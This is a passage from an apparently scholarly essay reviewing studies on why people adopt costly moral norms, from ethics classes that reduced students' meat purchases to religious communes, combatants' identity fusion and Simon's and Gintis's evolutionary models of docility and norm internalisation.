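At a petrol station in Virginia, Bolderdijk and colleagues put up signs offering coupons for a free tyre check. Over 22 days, drivers took 11 coupons from the sign about the environment, 7 from a sign that gave no reason, 5 from one about safety and none from one about money. The money sign did significantly worse than the environmental sign and the sign without a reason. The other differences were not statistically significant.

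So the environmental reason may have added nothing, while mentioning money seems to have put people off. A general dislike of self-interest would not explain this well, because the safety sign also appealed to a personal benefit and did not do clearly worse than the environmental one. People may not want to see themselves as someone who checks their tyres to save a few dollars. The researchers accept that money might persuade people better where the saving is large and new to them, as with home insulation. With only 23 coupons in total, a few more drivers could have changed the results.

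If people comply to win approval, their motive is instrumental, even when the message is about other people. Jordan and colleagues count concern for reputation among "prosocial motivations", so their results don't separate the effect of caring about others from the effect of wanting approval. Grant and Hofmann's observers worked in secret, but patients and colleagues could still see who used the gel. Approval is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Jordan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to harm someone else than to harm themselves, so some people may care about others' health for its own sake.

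### After the sign comes down

Grant and Hofmann left their signs up for the whole two weeks in which they measured the signs' effect. To find out whether staff had internalised anything, they would have had to take the signs down and check months later who still washed when nobody was watching. Grant and Hofmann warn that the effects of hand-washing campaigns often fade quickly. Even a lasting improvement might not mean that staff had acquired a new norm, because doctors and nurses already accept that they should not infect patients. The signs probably reminded them of that norm when they could act on it.

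The acts also required little effort. Using gel takes seconds, and the Istanbul patients could get a free vaccination before they went home. An appeal to other people's health that works for such small efforts might fail if the norm demanded a sacrifice.

Two car-sharing experiments in *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour* (2013) come closer to showing a change of motive, because the researchers measured recycling, which the messages had not mentioned. People who read environmental reasons for sharing cars then recycled more than a comparison group, while those who read financial reasons did not. Concern for the environment is a reason to recycle as well as to share a car, but saving petrol money is a reason only to share a car. In the second experiment, some people read both kinds of reason, and they recycled no more than the comparison group. Giving both reasons may have been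 the best way to get Jordan's newsletter readers to click a link, but here the financial reason seems to have stopped the environmental one from carrying over to recycling.

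## Giving up meat: what ethics teaching changes

When someone stops eating meat because of how farms treat animals, she gives up a pleasure and most of the benefit goes to the animals, though her health may also improve. The same rule can therefore be prudential for a man with heart disease and self-sacrificial for a healthy woman who loves bacon. The hospital signs about hand washing reminded staff of a norm they already accepted, but far fewer people think eating meat is wrong, so a teacher who argues that it is wrong is often trying to instil a new norm. Experiments in university classes have measured whether students endorse the norm afterwards, and whether they follow it for some weeks when they don't know that anyone is recording their meals.

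### Fifty minutes of discussion

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. In one of their weekly small-group meetings, about half the groups discussed the ethics of eating meat and the rest discussed charity. The meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that modern farming makes animals suffer greatly and that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify this suffering. They could also watch an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms, and a third of those who answered a later questionnaire said they had watched all of it. The charity groups read an article by Singer, who argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save someone's life.

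The three philosophers disagreed about what would happen. Cokelet and Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected the meat groups to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because his earlier research had found little sign that ethics professors behave better than their colleagues.

About a week after the discussions, 1,032 students answered an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students who paid with their student cards. The table shows only purchases of at least $4.99, since cheaper ones were often snacks and drinks.

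| | Discussed meat | Discussed charity |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Agree that they should feel guilty if they eat it | 37% | 25% |
| Plan to avoid it when they can | 42% | 37% |
| Purchases containing meat, before the discussion | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Purchases containing meat, afterwards | 45.3% | 51.9% |

Schwitzgebel was wrong, at least about students, who did buy less meat after the discussion. It changed their views of what was right more than it changed their plans. They mostly cut down a little, and of the 133 students with at least five of these larger purchases after the discussion, only one seemed to have become a vegetarian.

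The researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random, especially in the autumn classes. But students didn't know in advance which groups would discuss meat, and both sets of students had been buying the same share of meat before the discussions. A second measure showed no effect. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a good choice of vegan dishes, and only 10 per cent of those who used it bought a meal without meat, whichever topic they had discussed. But only a third of students used the voucher, and it recorded just one purchase for each.

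Most students had their discussion in November or on 1 December, and the receipts ran until 29 December. The effect did not shrink over that time, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimate that it lasted at least several weeks. The students did not know that researchers would see their receipts, so they can't have been trying to please the researchers, although friends at the table could still see what they ate.

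It is less clear that the argument persuaded them. Students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical bought only slightly less of it than those who did not (a correlation of −0.13). The discussion may have prompted some students to act on a belief they already had, or made ham seem less appetising. It may also have changed what they thought other people did and approved of, which would matter on Bicchieri's account of norms. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions on meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

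The argument about charity did not make students more willing to give up luxuries. When asked whether they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries, students who had discussed charity agreed slightly less than those who had discussed meat. The charity group may have resented the criticism, or realised how much they would have to give up, since Singer's examples of luxury include spending $200 a month on restaurant meals. The second explanation would fit the idea that people find a norm harder to endorse when it demands more sacrifice. But the two topics differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone gave to charity.

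### The film and the discussion

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second experiment, run in autumn 2019 to find out whether the film was responsible. All 730 students read Rachels and discussed his argument, but only about half of the groups watched the film first. At the end, the teaching assistant left the room and students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others who were not taking the classes.

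| | Film | No film | Not in the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, before | 35% | 37% | – |
| The same, afterwards | 51% | 56% | – |
| Took the pledge | 36% | 41% | – |
| All purchases containing meat, before | 29.6% | 29.8% | 30.7% |
| The same, afterwards | 20.9% | 25.1% | 30.4% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more containing meat, before | 51.4% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
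| The same, afterwards | 36.7% | 46.8% | 53.0% |

Students' opinions evidently changed even without the film. The film may have had more influence on what they bought, but with so few students, the difference between those who saw it and those who didn't is uncertain. When the researchers allowed for repeated purchases by the same person, the odds that a purchase contained meat were 32 per cent lower with the film and 23 per cent lower without it, though the second figure only just reached statistical significance. Because every student was assigned the article and took part in a discussion, the experiment can't show which mattered.

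Students probably weren't just copying their teachers. Most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and their students' meat purchases still fell from 28 to 23 per cent. Among students with vegetarian assistants, purchases fell from 30 to 23 per cent. Classmates may have had more influence, at least on the pledge. The share of students who took it ranged from 5 to 79 per cent between groups. In one group, a student announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

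A third of the students who answered the later questionnaire said they had taken the pledge and kept it. Students were less successful at keeping longer commitments. Among those who agreed to eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month, 32 per cent of larger purchases after the discussion still contained meat, compared with 47 per cent for everyone else.

The receipts in this experiment covered about two months after the discussions, and the COVID-19 pandemic prevented a longer follow-up. The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante followed students for longer at Occidental College, also in California, after a talk on how meat production affects the climate and how eating less meat benefits health. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the share of these students' meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly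 its old level by the end of the year. But in a later analysis covering three years, published in 2023, Jalil and his colleagues found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of a reversal. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The talk gave both a moral reason and a prudential one, so the study can't show which of them lasted.

Most attempts to get people to eat less meat achieve very little. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies that measured what people ate or bought at least a day after the attempt began. On average, the attempts reduced consumption of meat and other animal products by 0.07 standard deviations, about as small as the effect of short health messages on people's intentions. Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25 standard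 deviations, but people may have replaced beef with chicken. The Riverside results are therefore better than one would expect. All of these class experiments took place in southern California, where students may be unusually receptive.

### Ethics professors at dinner

If an hour of discussion makes students eat less meat, we might expect years of studying ethics to do much more. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) reports a 2009 survey of 573 American professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked them how morally good or bad it is to regularly eat the meat of mammals, and later how much of it they ate themselves.

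| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate regularly eating mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Meals with such meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in how many had eaten it at their last evening meal was small enough to be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Rust trust the answers about that meal more than the weekly totals, which people can more easily understate. Of the professors who said they ate meat once a week, 21 per cent had eaten it at their last evening meal, although at most one in seven should have. Even so, about twice as many ethicists as professors outside philosophy said they never ate meat, and both groups, like other philosophers,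 understated their totals to about the same extent. Some ethicists may well have given up meat because of the arguments against eating it.

The survey was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Among ethicists, 27 per cent of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not condemn it. The share who condemned it was 41 percentage points higher among ethicists than among professors outside philosophy. If condemning it makes a professor 25 points less likely to eat it, the share who had eaten it should be about 10 points lower among ethicists (0.41 × 25). The observed difference was 8 points. Among the professors, as among the Riverside students, endorsing the norm went with eating less meat, but many who endorsed it still ate meat.

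Where the professors work may matter too. Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists behaved no better than other academics on most issues, but they held stricter views about vegetarianism and reported acting on them.

### Condemning meat and eating it anyway

An ethicist who eats meat may believe that she should not and want to stop, but lack the willpower. In Gibbard's terms, she accepts the norm but is not sufficiently in its grip. Schwitzgebel and Rust consider a stronger version, in which philosophical reflection reveals moral truths but has no effect on behaviour. Ethicists who condemned eating meat ate it at a lower rate, which is some evidence against that version, although people who never much liked meat may find it easier to condemn.

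Another explanation is that people mostly reason to justify what they were going to do anyway. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares reasoning to a lawyer who argues for whatever the client wants. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, say their findings fit Haidt's view, though they think other explanations fit too. They found that 8.5 per cent of the more obscure ethics books off the shelf in academic libraries were missing or over a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of similar philosophy books on other subjects. On Haidt's view, this could be because ethicists are good at finding reasons to keep a book.

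However, rationalisation does not explain the answers about meat very well. An ethicist who wanted to justify eating meat should have concluded that it is fine, much as DeScioli's Typists decided that the fairer rule was the one that paid them more. Many ethicists instead endorsed a norm against eating meat, even though they had just eaten it. They may still have had excuses for particular meals, but the survey did not cover these.

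Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, suggests that most people try to be about as good as their peers, whatever they believe morality requires. When he raised these issues at a conference dinner, a famous ethicist said his own aim was a B+. Schwitzgebel imagines Max, an ethics professor who convinces himself and tells his class that eating meat is wrong, then goes to the cafeteria and eats a cheeseburger. Max sees that his colleagues, friends and family eat meat. He now thinks less of everyone's behaviour, including his own, but feels no need to be better than they are.

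Max resembles Bicchieri's conditional followers, although Bicchieri thinks moral rules need not depend on beliefs about what others do. Schwitzgebel's evidence that people also follow moral rules conditionally is suggestive at best. In one experiment at a national park in Arizona, 8.0 per cent of visitors stole petrified wood when a sign said that many past visitors had taken some, compared with 1.7 per cent when a sign simply asked them not to. But even with the first sign, 92 per cent took nothing. Schwitzgebel calls his idea a conjecture and notes that researchers have questioned whether many of the supporting studies are reliable.

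His idea could explain why the students changed more readily than the professors seem to have. After a discussion in which classmates criticised factory farming, students may have thought that more of their peers were cutting down on meat. Reading another article on animal ethics would probably not change a professor's impression of what colleagues eat. Another suggestion is that professors had already made any changes they were going to make when they were students. That would explain why they no longer change, but if the changes lasted, ethicists should still eat clearly less meat than professors who never studied the subject.

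Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking professors who condemn eating meat whether they have tried to stop, and whether they would stop if their colleagues did. A weak-willed professor has probably tried to stop. Max has not tried, but he would give up meat if his colleagues did.

### When a preference becomes a moral value

Some people give up meat on moral grounds, while others do so for their health and may see nothing wrong with eating it. The psychologists Paul Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess compared the two groups in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (1997). They use "moralization" to mean the process by which something morally neutral, such as a taste for one food over another, takes on moral significance. Their other example is cigarette smoking, which many Americans came to see as wrong as well as unhealthy. Rozin and colleagues argue that this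 process makes people more likely to internalise a rule. They also expect it to help the rule spread, because parents pass on values to their children more effectively than they pass on preferences.

Moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting than health vegetarians did, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided a wider range of animal foods. The two groups liked meat about equally, although Rozin and colleagues had also expected moral vegetarians to like it less. A weaker taste for meat therefore doesn't explain why moral vegetarians avoided more foods. Their reason may just cover more foods, since an objection to killing animals rules out even a little chicken, which someone worried about her cholesterol could still eat.

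The comparison doesn't show how a preference becomes a value, because Rozin and colleagues questioned people who were already vegetarians. In *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2019) followed people as they learned about the suffering of farm animals through a university course or a series of videos. People were more likely to start seeing eating meat as a moral issue if thinking about it made them feel emotions such as guilt or disgust, and if they connected it with a moral principle they already held. Rachels's article can prompt that connection, because most readers already think it wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure.

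Ethical vegetarians may also keep to the diet for longer. In *Differences between health and ethical vegetarians*, Hoffman, Stallings and colleagues (2013) surveyed 292 vegetarians online, of whom 58 had started for their health and 234 for ethical reasons. The ethical group held their convictions more strongly and had been vegetarian for longer. When the researchers grouped people by their current reasons instead, the ethical vegetarians again had stronger convictions, but the difference in time on the diet was no longer statistically significant.

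These figures cannot show how many people in each group had given up vegetarianism, because the survey included only current vegetarians. A 2014 survey by Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, also included people who had gone back to eating meat. It found about five former vegetarians and vegans in the United States for every current one. Health was the only reason for starting that a majority of the former group gave, while most of the current group mentioned both health and protecting animals. This fits the idea that prudential reasons make it easier to start but are less likely to keep people going. However, former vegetarians may have forgotten or played down moral reasons they no longer act on, and people with two reasons may persist because they have two, whatever those reasons are.

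People in these surveys also chose their own reasons for giving up meat. Those who did it for the animals may already have been more determined, or had more vegetarian friends, than those who did it on a doctor's advice. Some who followed a doctor's advice may also have gone back to meat because they fell ill. A fairer test would randomly assign students to read Rachels's article or receive a cardiologist's advice, then compare the two groups' food receipts a year later.

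## Religious communes and fighters: costly norms that people do adopt

Some groups demand much greater sacrifices than giving up meat, and people still join them. The Shakers, a Christian sect with villages across the eastern United States, required celibacy, confession and the surrender of private property, and several of their villages lasted for more than a century. If sacrifice always made a norm hard to adopt, strict groups should break up sooner than lenient ones. Research on communes mostly measures how long a group keeps its norms, while studies of soldiers measure which norms they endorse and what they say they would do to uphold them.

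### Rules and survival in communes

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) uses historical data on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. Every commune depended on shared work, which tempted each member to leave the work to others. Sosis and Bressler counted the sacrifices and restrictions each commune imposed, including fasts, food taboos, limits on possessions, rules about sex and marriage, and restrictions on contact with outsiders.

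Religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these requirements as secular communes did. Among religious communes, those with more requirements lasted longer. The number of requirements explained 37 per cent of the variation in how long they lasted, after the researchers allowed for population, income and founding date. Among secular communes, the number of requirements made no detectable difference to how long they lasted.

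Sosis and Bressler were testing the costly signalling theory of religion. In this theory, a newcomer who gives up sex and savings shows the others that they can rely on her, because someone who only wants free meals is unlikely to give up so much. But the number of rules is a rough measure of sacrifice, since giving up coffee is much easier for most people than celibacy. It is also unclear whether having more rules helped communes survive or whether communes that survived for decades had more time to add rules.

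Modern communes give less reason to think that religion itself keeps a group together. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, by Bader, Mencken and Parker, followed 454 American communes from 1995. Larger and older communes, and those that owned their land, were more likely to survive. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival once the researchers controlled for such differences. They tested the effect of religion, not strictness, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about costly requirements.

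### Why members might gain from strict rules

The economist Laurence Iannaccone used self-interest to explain religious strictness in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992). He treated a congregation as a club whose members provide things for one another, such as lively services, friendship and help in illness. Half-hearted members enjoy these without adding much. A church can see who dresses oddly or refuses a drink more easily than it can check who sings with feeling or cares about a sick neighbour. Rules about dress and drink drive away people who don't value the club much. They also make outside amusements harder to enjoy, so the people who stay spend more time on the group.

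Suppose that belonging to a church is worth 10 to a devout member if everyone contributes, and 5 if only half do. The half-hearted members contribute nothing and get at most 3 from belonging. The church then bans alcohol and dancing, which makes belonging worth 4 less to each member. The half-hearted leave because they would lose more than they gain by staying. Everyone who remains contributes, so each devout member ends up with 6 (10 minus 4) instead of 5. The ban is therefore a norm of mutual advantage for the devout, although it looks like pure sacrifice to an outsider.

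A devout member who drank in secret would do better still, with 10. Iannaccone's argument therefore better explains why people might join a strict church than why they obey its rules when alone. In *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, named after a Christian group whose members farm in colonies and own their property in common, Sosis (2003) considers a related puzzle, which is why some religious groups require private rituals that can't signal anything to other members. He argues that performing rituals can strengthen belief, and that a believer finds the next ritual less of a burden than a sceptic would. On this view, the benefits of membership may draw people in, but they have to internalise the group's beliefs before the sacrifices seem worthwhile.

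The secular communes are a problem for Iannaccone's explanation, because socialists need to keep out free riders as much as Shakers do. Perhaps secular communes had too few rules for screening to work. Sosis has suggested instead that religious rules last because they rest on claims nobody can test. Members of a commune that bans private property to make everyone prosperous can see within a few years that they are still poor, but members of one that bans it to please God have no comparable way to tell whether the ban has failed.

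### Learning from people who pay

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that a teacher's sacrifice can make a belief easier to learn. A teacher may benefit from persuading people of something he doesn't believe, so learners look for what Henrich calls credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that would be against the teacher's interests if he did not believe what he said. For example, someone who claims that a strange mushroom is safe is more convincing if he eats one.

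Henrich models how a belief spreads along with a practice that demands sacrifice. People prefer to copy those who are doing well, and someone who fasts or gives away his money may seem to be doing badly. But his sacrifice also makes him more persuasive. Suppose that a preacher who only talks attracts ten listeners and convinces five, while one who has given away his house attracts eight and convinces seven. The more demanding creed then spreads faster. Once most adults follow the practice, children see them making sacrifices for the belief, come to share it, and make the same sacrifices themselves. If hardly anyone follows the practice, children see few such sacrifices and the belief may die out, unless a prestigious leader makes one that many people notice.

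The practice does not have to be useful for this process to work. Chudek, Zhao and Henrich make the same point in *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology* about norms that groups maintain through punishment and reputation, which can include food taboos that help nobody and practices that harm the whole group. They think competition between groups favours the useful norms over time. In Gintis's population model, costly norms spread along with useful ones.

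Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester tested Henrich's idea in *Religious actions speak louder than words* (2017). They asked Americans how much the adults who raised them had acted on their religion, for example by attending services, doing charity work or making personal sacrifices. People who remembered more of these actions were more likely to believe in God and more certain that God exists. This held even when the researchers controlled for how strongly the participants' upbringing had stressed religion in general.

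However, a believer may remember her parents as more sincere than they were. Believing in God also requires less sacrifice than following a demanding rule, and the study did not test whether people had adopted such a rule. A vegetarian teacher is closer to what Henrich has in mind, but in the second Riverside experiment, students with vegetarian teaching assistants cut down on meat only slightly more than other students.

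### Libyan revolutionaries

A commune can give its members company and security in return for their sacrifices, but a soldier who dies gets no such benefit. In *Brothers in arms*, Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues (2014) questioned 179 men from Libyan battalions that fought Muammar Gaddafi's forces in 2011. Forty-two had fought at the front, and the other 137 had supported them.

The researchers showed each man pictures of a small circle, which stood for him, and a large circle, which stood for a group. The circles overlapped to different degrees, and he picked the picture that best described his relationship with the group. They counted him as fused with the group if he chose the picture with the small circle completely inside the large one. Identity fusion is a strong feeling of being one with a group without losing one's sense of self. Psychologists distinguish it from identifying with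 a group, as a supporter does with a football team.

Nearly all the men were fused with their families and their battalions. When they had to choose the group they felt closest to, 45 per cent of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 per cent of the other men, according to The Conversation's *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity*. Only 1 per cent were fused with Libyans who had supported the revolution but never joined a battalion. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms 'bond like family'* (2014), Whitehouse says the fighters thought these supporters could not understand what they had been through.

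Coming under fire together may have bonded the men at the front, or men who already felt close to their battalion may have been more likely to go there. The researchers questioned them only after they had fought, so they could not tell whether the closeness came first. The pictures also measured how the men felt about a group, not what they would give up for it or why.

### Fighters against the Islamic State

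Gómez, Atran and colleagues asked more directly about sacrifice in *The devoted actor's will to fight* (2017). In February and March 2016 they interviewed 56 men in northern Iraq who had fought the Islamic State at the village of Kudilah, which many veterans called the fiercest battle of their lives. They used similar circles to measure fusion and also looked for sacred values, which a person refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. For most of the Kurds these were an independent Kurdistan or "Kurdeity", meaning Kurdish language, heritage and land. More than half of the Arab militiamen held the unity of Iraq sacred.

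Each fighter said which of five things he would do for such a value: die, let his family suffer, carry out a suicide attack, kill civilians, and torture women and children. His score was the number he accepted.

| Group | Men interviewed | Wounded in battle | Average score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peshmerga (Kurdish regional forces) | 19 | 63% | 2.56 |
| Kurds in the Iraqi army | 17 | 47% | 1.82 |
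| Sunni Arab militia | 20 | 45% | 1.70 |

The researchers then asked the men to imagine a conflict between a sacred value and a group they were fused with, and to choose one. Fifty-nine per cent chose a value over their family at least once, and those men also accepted more of the five acts than the others did. When the researchers gave people in Spain a similar choice, more than 77 per cent chose their family.

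These men had already risked their lives, which makes their talk about dying easier to believe, and those who had been wounded had higher scores. Gómez and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers match behaviour. The evidence is fairly weak, because a wound depends partly on luck and on where a commander sends someone. The Peshmerga had both the most wounds and the highest scores, so the link may partly reflect differences between the groups. Men may also have come to value the cause more because they had suffered for it, as dissonance theory would predict.

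The score is a poor measure of self-sacrifice. Two of the five acts, killing civilians and torturing women and children, harm other people but don't necessarily require the fighter to give anything up. A man who accepted only those two would score higher than one who was willing to die but would do nothing else on the list. The score may therefore be a better measure of how far a fighter would go for a value than of how much he would sacrifice for it.

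### Comrades or cause

Whitehouse's general theory in *Dying for the group* (2018) is that people who go through a terrible experience together, or who believe they share ancestry, come to feel that the same things define them and the group. They fuse with the group, regard its members as family, and will die to defend them when it is in danger. They then need little persuasion or punishment to follow the norm "never abandon your comrades".

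The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected to the theory in *Dying for your group, or for your ideas?* (2018). He accepts that fusion is one route to self-sacrifice but argues that it can't explain people who die for an ideology, such as jihadi terrorists and members of cults that commit mass suicide. Other critics doubted that extreme acts in war are truly sacrificial. Fighters depend on one another, and a man who proves loyal may gain comrades who will protect him. Such loyalty could therefore benefit fighters on average, even if some die because of it.

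Atran, Sheikh and Gomez (2014), in *Devoted actors sacrifice for close comrades and sacred cause*, had already criticised the Libyan study for leaving out values and for lacking a proper comparison group, since practically all the men were fused and involved in the fighting. They described a survey that asked people in two Moroccan communities with links to militant jihad how willing they were to make costly sacrifices, including fighting and dying. Only those who were fused with a family-like group and also held Islamic law sacred were, on average, more willing than unwilling. But the later study in Iraq had much the same comparison problem as the Libyan one, since every fighter in it had both a sacred value and a group he was fused with.

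*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* used six online surveys to compare fusion with sacred values and moral convictions. All three were associated with endorsing fighting and dying for a cause, but fusion predicted this best. The researchers warn that this may be only because their questionnaire for fusion was better than those for the other two.

The disagreement between the two sides has also become harder to define. According to *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, recent work allows people to be fused with abstractions and values, such as freedom or democracy, as well as with groups. If a Kurdish fighter can be fused with the idea of Kurdistan, his choice of Kurdistan over his family no longer counts against fusion. That paper's title also indicates that fusion activated by a shared bad experience can fade. Yet *Identity fusion can foster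 intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* lists lasting attachment among the four principles that distinguish fusion from ordinary identification.

### Repaid, merged or at a loss

Three things could explain why someone follows a very demanding norm. She may get enough in return to make up for what she gives up, as Iannaccone's churchgoers do. She may have come to see the group as part of herself, so that its gain feels like her own. Or she may follow the norm at a real loss because she thinks it is right.

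If people follow a commune's norms because they benefit in return, they should leave when they can do better elsewhere. The economist Ran Abramitzky found this pattern in Israeli kibbutzim, communes that traditionally shared income equally. Members with more education and skills, who could earn most outside, were more likely to leave. People may also expect their reward in the next life, and a fighter who sincerely believes in paradise may expect to gain by dying. That can't explain why the secular Kurdish fighters of the PKK were willing to risk death. Gómez and colleagues describe them as the only force to hold its ground against the Islamic State in the summer of 2014. But they might still have expected honour for themselves or safety for their families.

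Gómez and colleagues asked the fighters in Iraq to rate each side's physical strength and its "spiritual" strength, which the men understood as inner conviction. Fighters were more willing to make sacrifices if they thought their own side had the stronger convictions, while ratings of physical strength made no reliable difference. This is some evidence against a simple calculation of the odds, because soldiers who fight only when they expect to win and survive should be more willing when their side has more men and guns. However, people in one of the Spanish surveys thought conviction mattered even more than physical strength for winning a battle. If the fighters agreed, those who thought their side had the stronger convictions may simply have expected to win.

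The idea that a follower's sense of self widens to include the group is harder to test. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* argues that fusion leads to self-sacrificial acts because it blurs the line between helping the group and helping oneself. That would explain how a soldier came to follow a norm of dying for his battalion, but the norm still demands sacrifice, because he loses his life whether or not he feels at one with the group.

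Researchers could look for cases where following the norm would harm the group. For example, a battalion that treats prisoners humanely might find that shooting them would make its own men safer. A soldier who had spared them only for the battalion's sake would now want to shoot them, but one who thought killing prisoners was wrong would not. The choice between family and sacred value was a test of this kind, and it suggests that many fighters cared about something besides the people closest to them. But they were only moving a circle on a screen, and some may have thought that an independent Kurdistan was the best protection their families could have.

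Atran favours the view that people act at a real loss. On a page published by CRIC (2017), an Oxford centre that studies intractable conflicts, he describes devoted actors as people moved by duty, whose acts are "dissociated from likely risks or rewards". In an earlier experiment that fits this view, Jeremy Ginges, Atran and colleagues offered Israeli settlers and Palestinians hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something they held sacred. Adding money or other material benefits to a deal made them angrier about it, whereas someone weighing gains against losses should have liked it better. But the participants gave up nothing by refusing an imaginary offer, and they may have wanted to look like people who couldn't be bought.

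The clearest evidence of a real loss would be a person keeping a costly norm in secret, with no benefit to her group or reputation. Private rituals come close, since nobody would know if a member of a strict church skipped a fast at home, although she may still believe that God is watching.

### Those who left, refused or never joined

Sosis and Bressler's sample of 83 communes includes only groups that attracted enough people to enter the historical record. It leaves out founders whose rules were so harsh that nobody joined, and groups that collapsed within weeks probably left few documents. Most nineteenth-century Americans never joined a commune, and a strict commune can last for decades while most of its early members leave, provided that others replace them. Its survival therefore shows that some people will follow its norms, but not that a typical person would find them easy to follow.

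The studies of fighters omit even more people. Gómez and colleagues interviewed men who had fought at Kudilah, but not the Iraqi soldiers who abandoned their posts when the Islamic State took Mosul in 2014. Some men who do fight may not have internalised the norm at all. COAR, which analyses conflicts for aid organisations, reports that Libya's militias seldom force young men to enlist, but that unspoken pressure from friends and society often draws them in. A man may join because he would be ashamed to stay at home, and fuse with his battalion only later, under fire. Researchers who first met him at the front could not distinguish him from a man who had volunteered for the cause. They would need to question young men before any of them enlisted, and then find out who joined, refused or deserted.

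## Gintis's model: how costly norms can spread with useful ones

Some of the Kurdish fighters said they would die for a value, and the Shakers gave up having children. Natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, so it is puzzling that humans can come to care about such norms. Evolutionary theorists have tried to explain this with mathematical models of how far a norm spreads through a whole population and whether it lasts from one generation to the next. Gains and losses in these models are changes in fitness, the number of children a person can expect to have.

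### Simon's tax on people who learn

In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon began with the fact that people learn most of what they know from others. We avoid hot stoves without having touched one, and many people believe that less cholesterol would be good for them, though they can't judge the medical evidence. Simon called this readiness to accept teaching docility. A docile person picks up useful skills, and other people tend to support her because she behaves as they think proper. But if she takes lessons on trust, she will sometimes accept one that benefits others but leaves her worse off. Simon compared these lessons to a tax on the benefits of docility.

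Suppose docility gives a person d extra children on average, but the altruistic lessons she accepts along with the useful ones reduce her number of children by c. Altruists help everyone, docile or not, so their help does not affect who has more children. Docile people have more children than others as long as d is greater than c. If d is 0.5 and c is 0.2, docile people average 0.3 more children than others, and docility and altruism spread together. If a society demanded sacrifices that raised c above 0.5, docile people would gradually die out.

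Simon also worked out how much sacrifice a society should ask of its altruists, assuming that each further sacrifice helps others less than the one before. While altruists are rare, the society does best in the long run by asking little of them, so that they multiply. If they make up a tenth of the population, it should stop asking for more when another unit of sacrifice would bring others less than ten units of help. Once everyone is an altruist, it can keep asking until another unit of sacrifice would bring others less than one unit of help.

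Because c is measured in children, much of what people ordinarily call sacrifice adds almost nothing to it. Simon remarked that Don Juan was presumably fitter than Croesus or Caesar. Few people have fewer descendants because they gave to charity or queued to vote, so a society can teach such norms with very little loss of fitness. Celibacy, by contrast, makes c about as large as it can be.

### A gene for internalising norms

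Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, turned Simon's idea into a model in which genes and culture change together. The model has a single gene with two versions, or alleles. People with at least one copy of the first allele can internalise norms, while those with two copies of the other cannot. The capacity reduces fitness by a fraction u, because it makes demands on the body and brain. A useful norm, such as good hygiene or hard work, multiplies fitness by 1 + t. In Gintis's simulations, u is 0.05 and t is 0.3, so someone who has internalised the useful norm has a fitness of 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.235, compared with 1 for someone who cannot internalise norms.

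Gintis argues that a person who can't internalise the useful norm may not wash or work hard, even though doing so would benefit them, because people pursue what they want, which is only roughly what would maximise their fitness. Human culture changed too quickly for natural selection to keep people's wants up to date, so a way of instilling new wants was valuable. In *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality* (2011), he gives the example of children who spend years learning to hunt and prepare food. These skills bring a child no immediate benefit, so children who respond to their elders' rewards and punishments learn more and later leave more descendants.

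In the model, a child who can internalise norms is equally likely to follow either parent when the parents differ. Neighbours, rituals and schools then put pressure on those who did not pick up the norm at home. A fraction γ (gamma) of them adopt it if almost everyone else follows it, and half that fraction do if only half the population follows it.

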